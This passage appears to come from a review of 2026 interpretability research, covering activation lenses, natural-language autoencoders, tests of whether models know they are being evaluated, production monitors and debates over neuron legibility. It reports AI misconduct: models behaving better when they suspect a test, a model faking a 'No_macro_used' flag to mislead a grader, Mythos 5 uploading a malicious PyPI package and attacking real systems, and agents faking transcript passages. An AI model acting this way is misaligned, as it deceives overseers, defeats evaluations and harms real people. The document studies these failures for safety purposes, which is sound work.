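They also tested the prediction that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" became prominent in the lens. Removing the representations of these words undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence than a plausible list of words, because the prediction could easily have failed.

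In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey published a revision, the J++ lens, in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so they grouped similar activations, computed a matrix for each group, and learned a weight for each matrix. The learned weights mostly discard the noisy groups. The revision also filters out spurious words and changes how gradients pass through the network, using layerwise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. The J++ lens is still a single matrix per layer, so like the original, it depends on a linear map being good enough.

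### Does the model know it is being tested?

Developers test models in invented scenarios to find out how they would behave in real ones. If a model recognises a scenario as a test and behaves better because of it, the test is misleading. Some models write that they suspect they are being tested, but a model could also suspect this without writing it down.

Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before NLAs existed. Its researchers used SAE features and difference vectors to find representations of fake or suspicious situations, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests when they suppressed these representations. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used this work as his first example of the research his team at Google DeepMind now wants to do. Gurnee and colleagues later got similar results with the J-lens. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in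 the lens during alignment tests, and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not shown before.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the most detailed study, on Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the transcript they present, the model did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

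To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if the NLA's description of any of these tokens referred directly to a benchmark or test setting, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". Descriptions of only the task, such as "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code", did not count. An automated grader applied this criterion and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

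Nobody can observe what the model really believes, so they changed things that should make it more or less suspicious:

| Comparison | Result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tests against real use | Awareness above 5% in 10 tests, 7 of which had no written suspicion; 4% in Claude Code sessions | The NLA may react to the style of test questions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Awareness rose and fell as expected in all six tests | The NLA reads the same activations that the steering changes |
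| More realistic prompts | Awareness equal or lower in all 11 tests, with several differences within noise | The realistic versions also differ in style |

The 4% was two of 50 sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the tests with real requests that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful, which makes it less likely that the NLA responds only to harmful content.

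The percentages do not say how strongly the model believes it is in a test, or how often. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critical article on NLAs, quotes 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. If each token had an independent chance p of a positive description, then

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.26, so p ≈ 0.6%

With 500 tokens instead of 50, the same p would give 95%. Real tokens are not independent, but the example shows how much the figure depends on the number sampled. Sampling can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected it less often than the model wrote about it, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions.

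### Which checks are independent

The steering result mostly shows that the NLA can read a particular direction, not that the two methods agree. If researchers add a "this is a test" vector to the activations, a working NLA's output should mention it, whether or not that suspicion would have been present without steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also steering away from test awareness. This lowered the NLA's measure of awareness below its normal level, so something related to that direction was already present.

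The changes to the prompts are more independent of the NLA because they don't edit the activations directly. But Claude rewrote the prompts, a separate Claude grader judged how realistic they were, and the NLA started as a copy of Opus 4.6. If Claude models share a mistaken idea of what a test looks like, the rewritten prompts and the NLA could both reflect it. Agreement with SAE features has a different weakness, because SAEs and NLAs both learn by reconstructing activations and so may both favour whatever contributes most to the variation in those activations. A matching feature is still useful support, though, since an SAE has much less capacity to produce made-up content.

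The best evidence that a model's awareness of fake or suspicious situations affects its behaviour comes from experiments that suppressed representations of those situations. The J-lens experiments and the earlier work on Sonnet 4.5 chose the directions to suppress in different ways, and both found that suppressing them can make a model behave worse. Once a direction has been chosen, this evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone has described the direction correctly. It is less certain what the representations mean. A direction for "fake" may also represent general wariness, and suppressing it could make the model less careful in real situations too.

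Together, the methods support the content claim that Claude models represent the possibility of a test without writing it down, and that this sometimes affects their behaviour. Anthropic did all of this work on its own models. None of it explains the algorithm by which a model detects a test or selects its response.

For newer models, how suspecting a test affects them may become a more important question than whether they suspect one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This leaves few unsuspecting runs for comparison, which makes suppressing the suspicion inside the model more valuable but also harder to check.

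### Monitors in production

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the published error rates. An NLA also needs a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes and SAEs need much less compute, so they can be run much more widely.

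The argument for such monitors is that the alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, has weaknesses. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

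Laboratories also use internal readings before release. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 covers evaluation awareness, and the Russian and calculator cases began in the audit of that model. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a transcript in which the model had used a macro despite an instruction not to, and had added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The NLA's output described this as a trick to mislead the grader. The code shows that the variable's value is wrong, but the claim about the motive comes from the NLA.

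### Incident investigations

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took these statements at face value and later said it should not have.

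Most of the evidence for the new assessment was behavioural. Researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, and it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown individual tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic says the analysis of activations "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. This wording is appropriately cautious, and the conclusion about biased reasoning would hold without the interpretability evidence.

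The investigation also shows why internal evidence would be valuable. The new chain-of-thought monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Lindsey says his team worked on this assessment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues also investigated for UK AISI, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by rerunning the exercise in simulation and questioning the model. It often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.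 Because the researchers did not read the model's activations, their results support the finding of biased reasoning independently of any verbalizer, but do not show what the model represented internally when it attacked.

Other investigations have had no evidence from inside the models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and they could no longer question the main model. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small passages that agents had successfully faked.

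### The risk of over-reading

Anthropic introduced NLAs to the public as a method that "does speak for itself", unlike SAEs and attribution graphs, whose output trained researchers must interpret. Critics object that a fluent paragraph about what a model believes looks more like a finding than a list of features does, so readers may not ask which parts are invented. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* stresses that the descriptions contain false claims and depend on the layer, and argues that even repeated themes need independent confirmation before an auditor relies on them.

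Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede most of this. They describe the verbalizer as a black box and acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. They reply that NLAs are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. They also argue that the verbalizer has less to guess from than someone who questions the model afterwards, because it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation. They add that its reports may be honest even when the model's would not be, because its training rewards a complete description. These arguments are reasonable, but the last two are predictions about NLAs rather than test results.

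The recommended procedure worked in the Russian case, where the researchers found faulty training data that anyone with access could inspect. Claims about motives rarely lead to such concrete evidence. In the macro case, there is a suspicious variable and a plausible description, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no experiment that tests the motive in that model. They did run one in a simpler setting with Opus 4.6, where a system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did when steered in a random direction. The edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile, and it apparently did not recur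 on Anthropic's public interface.

An NLA description that mentions no deception is much weaker evidence than one that does, because a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but that "failure to do so tells us little".

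Readers can also infer too much from mental terms. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and Hugging Face warns that calling the J-space "conscious" would be premature. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), outside neuroscientists who work on the workspace theory, see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. They developed their commentary through several rounds of exchange with Lindsey, and Anthropic's researchers changed their paper partly in response, so the commentary is closer to a collaborative review than to an independent replication.

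*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns against rewarding models for activations that look harmless when decoded, since the models might just learn to produce activations that decode that way. Gurnee and colleagues' ethical training did not reward the lens output directly, but it made words such as "honest" more prominent there. An auditor who finds "honest" in the lens output of a model trained this way needs to check whether the representation still makes the model behave honestly, as Gurnee and colleagues did by removing it.

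## How much of a whole model can be read

In October 2026, two researchers published very different figures for how much of a large language model people can understand. Cammarata, of Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function that a person can describe. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His comment appears in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

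Both could be right, because they count different things. Estimates of this kind have used at least five measures:

| What is counted | Estimate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with one describable job | About 90% | Qwen3-32B |
| Activations that sparse features reproduce | All but an error of about 22% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompts on which sparse features alone give the model's top answer | About 50% | 18-layer test model |
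| Influence on the answer that features trace back to the prompt | About 61%, for one prompt | 18-layer test model |
| Inner workings explained | Less than 0.01% | The best models |

The three middle figures come from Ameisen and colleagues, who used cross-layer transcoders. None of the five figures can be converted into another. Suppose 90% of neurons have a correct description and a behaviour depends on 200 neurons, as verb agreement does in Llama-3.1-8B. About 20 of the 200 would lack a correct description, and the descriptions of the other 180 would not explain how the model picks out the subject of the sentence.

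Nobody can check Hilton's figure of 0.01% directly, since that would require a list of everything there is to explain, but counting weights gives a rough test. In a model with a trillion weights, 0.01% is 100 million, slightly less than the whole of GPT-2 small. Researchers have not fully explained GPT-2 small, so his figure is reasonable by this count.

### The case that neurons are already legible

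Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

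In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, in an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects newer models, better tools and a different criterion, so it does not measure how much easier to interpret neurons have become.

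The essay also reinterprets the examples that persuaded many researchers, including Cammarata himself, that networks pack unrelated concepts together. All of them come from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model:

- **The cat and car neuron.** Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share.
- **The car and dog circuit.** In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.
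- **The last layer.** Almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that researchers have made since, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of them became so.

The retraining is the best evidence of the three, because he changed the architecture and observed the result. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combined unrelated concepts whenever they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition as the reason neurons in InceptionV1 combine unrelated concepts, but only indirect evidence about language models.

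For language models, Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond during training to inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. But people can find a connection between almost any two things afterwards, so the explanation is much more convincing when someone has observed the neuron changing during training.

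Cammarata puts little weight on the 90%. The share depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The share also depends on whether, say, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. When he looked more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He says he included an overall number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

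### Predicting a neuron from its description

A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, supplied the technical evidence. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward layers of such a model contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

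1. **Detection.** A judge model used the description to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
2. **Simulation.** A model used the description to guess the neuron's strength at each token. Within the range of strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that was possible to repair.
3. **Writing new text.** Agents used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

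These tests don't depend on what counts as one concept, because they only check whether a description predicts the neuron. Passing the third is impressive, since a vague description would be little help in beating 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The first is easier than it sounds. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would still do well against random passages.

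Tigges and colleagues also found that the model depends mostly on strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be an increase of 0.058, lowering the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. They conclude that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest, but acknowledge that some really are polysemantic.

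### Objections and replies

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the work was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

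Potts does not dismiss interpretability in general. The year before, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them. His "hunch" remark came before the tests of neuron descriptions, which have since answered part of it. The tests do not answer his other point, because a network in which every neuron has a good description could still be too large to follow.

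One group has put numbers on this problem. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed went up:

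| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

They also found that the figures for Goodfire's model depend on how the neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share it needs to 12%.

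The router may also make neurons in such models look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

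These results are compatible with the 90% estimate, which is about whether each neuron has a function that can be described, and which the group plans to test next. But they show that even with good descriptions, a person would still have a lot to read. At ten seconds per description, reading about 286,000 neurons would take about 800 hours, for a single token. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, as in the circuits of Arora and colleagues, but reading only those gives a partial explanation of that behaviour.

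Independent checks matter here because Goodfire has a commercial stake in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some support has come from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

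### What a label leaves open

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows that a neuron can have more than one reasonable label. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the same name, "John", both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about John the Gospel writer. Someone who looked only at the neuron's inputs would see an odd mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

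Even an accurate label for both input and output is a content claim. It need not settle the algorithm. Consider an invented neuron that promotes "Austin" and receives two signals, a for a Texan city and b for a question about capitals, each of which is 0 or 1. It could combine them in either of these ways:

output₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output₂ = ReLU(a + b)

Suppose one unit fires only if a text both mentions a Texan city and asks about a capital, and another fires if the text does either. On a dataset in which Texan cities and questions about capitals always appear together, the two units would fire on exactly the same texts and get the same label. On a sentence about a barbecue in Dallas, only the second would fire.

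The choice of texts therefore limits what a label can establish. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point in response to Goodfire. Researchers first studied models' internals partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tried, and labels that fit ordinary text may not hold there.

Tigges and colleagues go somewhat beyond labels by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then sorting its activity into roles on that basis. This would reveal the difference between the two "Austin" neurons if the texts included the right cases, but it still describes the network one neuron at a time. In the Pizza networks, for example, the doubling of the angle appears only in the neurons' combined output, so no list of individual labels would include that step.

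Shone and Dunlap also report that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. For these facts, a reader can tell which concepts the model uses without knowing how it combines them.

Neuron labels can be useful even without an explanation of the algorithm. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons chosen by label also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. They also helped explain why many methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide that knowledge instead of removing it.

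### What sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce

Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features. They are the model's own units, so a list of all of them leaves nothing out. An SAE leaves an error, z − ẑ, which is the difference between the real activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who spent much of 2024 working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, describe this error as significant and see no sign of it going away. They think a perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but is unrealistic. They also doubt that the size of the error is informative, since in their view nobody knows what an error of, say, 10% means for the things people want to do with an SAE.

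A small invented example shows why. Suppose an activation holds two independent pieces of information, the topic of the text, with a variance of 99, and whether the situation looks like a test, with a variance of 1. An SAE that copies the topic perfectly and misses the other piece entirely would have

fraction of variance explained = 1 − 1/100 = 0.99

This SAE would be useless for investigating whether the model recognises tests. But a residue of 20% could also consist mostly of variation that no later layer uses, in which case the SAE would have missed little of importance.

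The unexplained part of a model's computation has sometimes contained information relevant to safety. This happened when Haiku refused the scrambled malware request and when Smith and colleagues tried to detect new jailbreaks. The average error did not indicate this in either case.

### Models trained to be readable

OpenAI researchers have tried making the model itself easier to read. They trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to explain. Leo Gao, who worked on these models, compares them with GPT-2's name circuit in a December 2025 post, *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. The name circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,600 channels in total. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons were enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao says a person can often understand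 such a circuit fully in a day.

The test was also somewhat stricter, because Gao and his colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the pretraining text, not just prompts from the same task. But the experiments with nonsense rules showed that a small circuit can pass an ablation test and still use a different algorithm from the full model.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making a model's weights sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Gao accepts that the approach cannot scale to frontier models, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues see no sign that methods of this kind will become efficient enough for such models.

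Gao also points out that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. So even in a model designed to be interpretable, researchers have explained only selected behaviours. His next target is an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, from 2018. He thinks what researchers learn from it could help them understand GPT-2, and that they might also connect a sparse model to an existing one to explain a narrow part of what the existing model does.

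### Is complete understanding the right goal?

Gao gives two reasons for aiming at full understanding. The first is that some explanations are very hard to distinguish from outside. A well-behaved model and a scheming one, which hides its aims until it can act on them, may give the same answers. He compares testing from outside with debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test yields little information, and the combined results may be misleading. A proper debugger shows all at once which assumptions were wrong.

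The second part is about future models. If developers know why a safety method works, they have some idea whether it will still work on a very different system. Otherwise, they may get no warning before it fails.

Gao adds that the field can measure progress towards this goal. He says every existing method scores zero on the most demanding tests researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. These tests include causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs whenever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

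A commenter on his post doubts that the goal is coherent, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Researchers could instead aim to answer any one question given enough time, but a perfect answer would still require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model that might invalidate it. If they settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. The commenter still wants much of this research to continue, partly because it may transfer better to future systems.

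Nanda, Engels and colleagues support that pragmatic approach with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, even though they had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

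They therefore want researchers to choose a problem that matters, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first. They think ambitious reverse-engineering should also be judged by whether it helps with such tasks, however large its reconstruction error. This view comes partly from their own work with SAEs, in which they learned little from months of reducing the error but soon found where SAEs fell short when they tried to detect harmful requests. They acknowledge that a stand-in task can mislead too, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions might score perfectly and miss real deception.

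A reader of their post objected that the biggest scientific advances rarely come from people who can predict how those advances will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs this way. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that incremental methods can reduce risk considerably. The historical examples are weak evidence for either side because we have no count of the curious people whose work led nowhere.

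The Sonnet 4.5 audit also partly answers Potts's complaint, made in August 2025, that he could not yet point to a case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without any known help from circuits or activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail, as they had begun to do with Sonnet 4.5.

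Anthropic changed its priorities in December 2026 for similar but more urgent reasons. Lindsey argues that the company needs help with problems it already has, such as investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and a complete account that arrives in ten years would be too late to help them. The team still does basic science, but it now also studies models at levels of description other than individual components.

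Which goal makes more sense depends partly on the question. One good intervention can be enough to show that a model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. Showing that a model has no hidden aims is harder, because researchers would have to rule them out everywhere they might be, and a partial reading leaves most of those places unexamined. Gao's argument is strongest for this second kind of question, but researchers can't currently answer it for any large model by pursuing either goal.

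One could also argue that nothing is missing, because anyone with a copy of an open model has all its weights and can reproduce every multiplication it performs. On this view, the mechanism is already known, and interpretability researchers add a shorter description for human readers. The XOR experiments lend this some support. If two different algorithms fit the same network perfectly, there may be no fact about which one it "really" runs, even though the network has a single, exact set of weights.

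This view is right that researchers are not looking for a hidden part of the model. But they can use the weights to predict the model's output on a prompt only by running the model on it, so they could miss a backdoor or a hidden aim that affects only prompts nobody has tried. Similarly, a computer can execute a compiled program perfectly while its owner doesn't know that it contains a virus.
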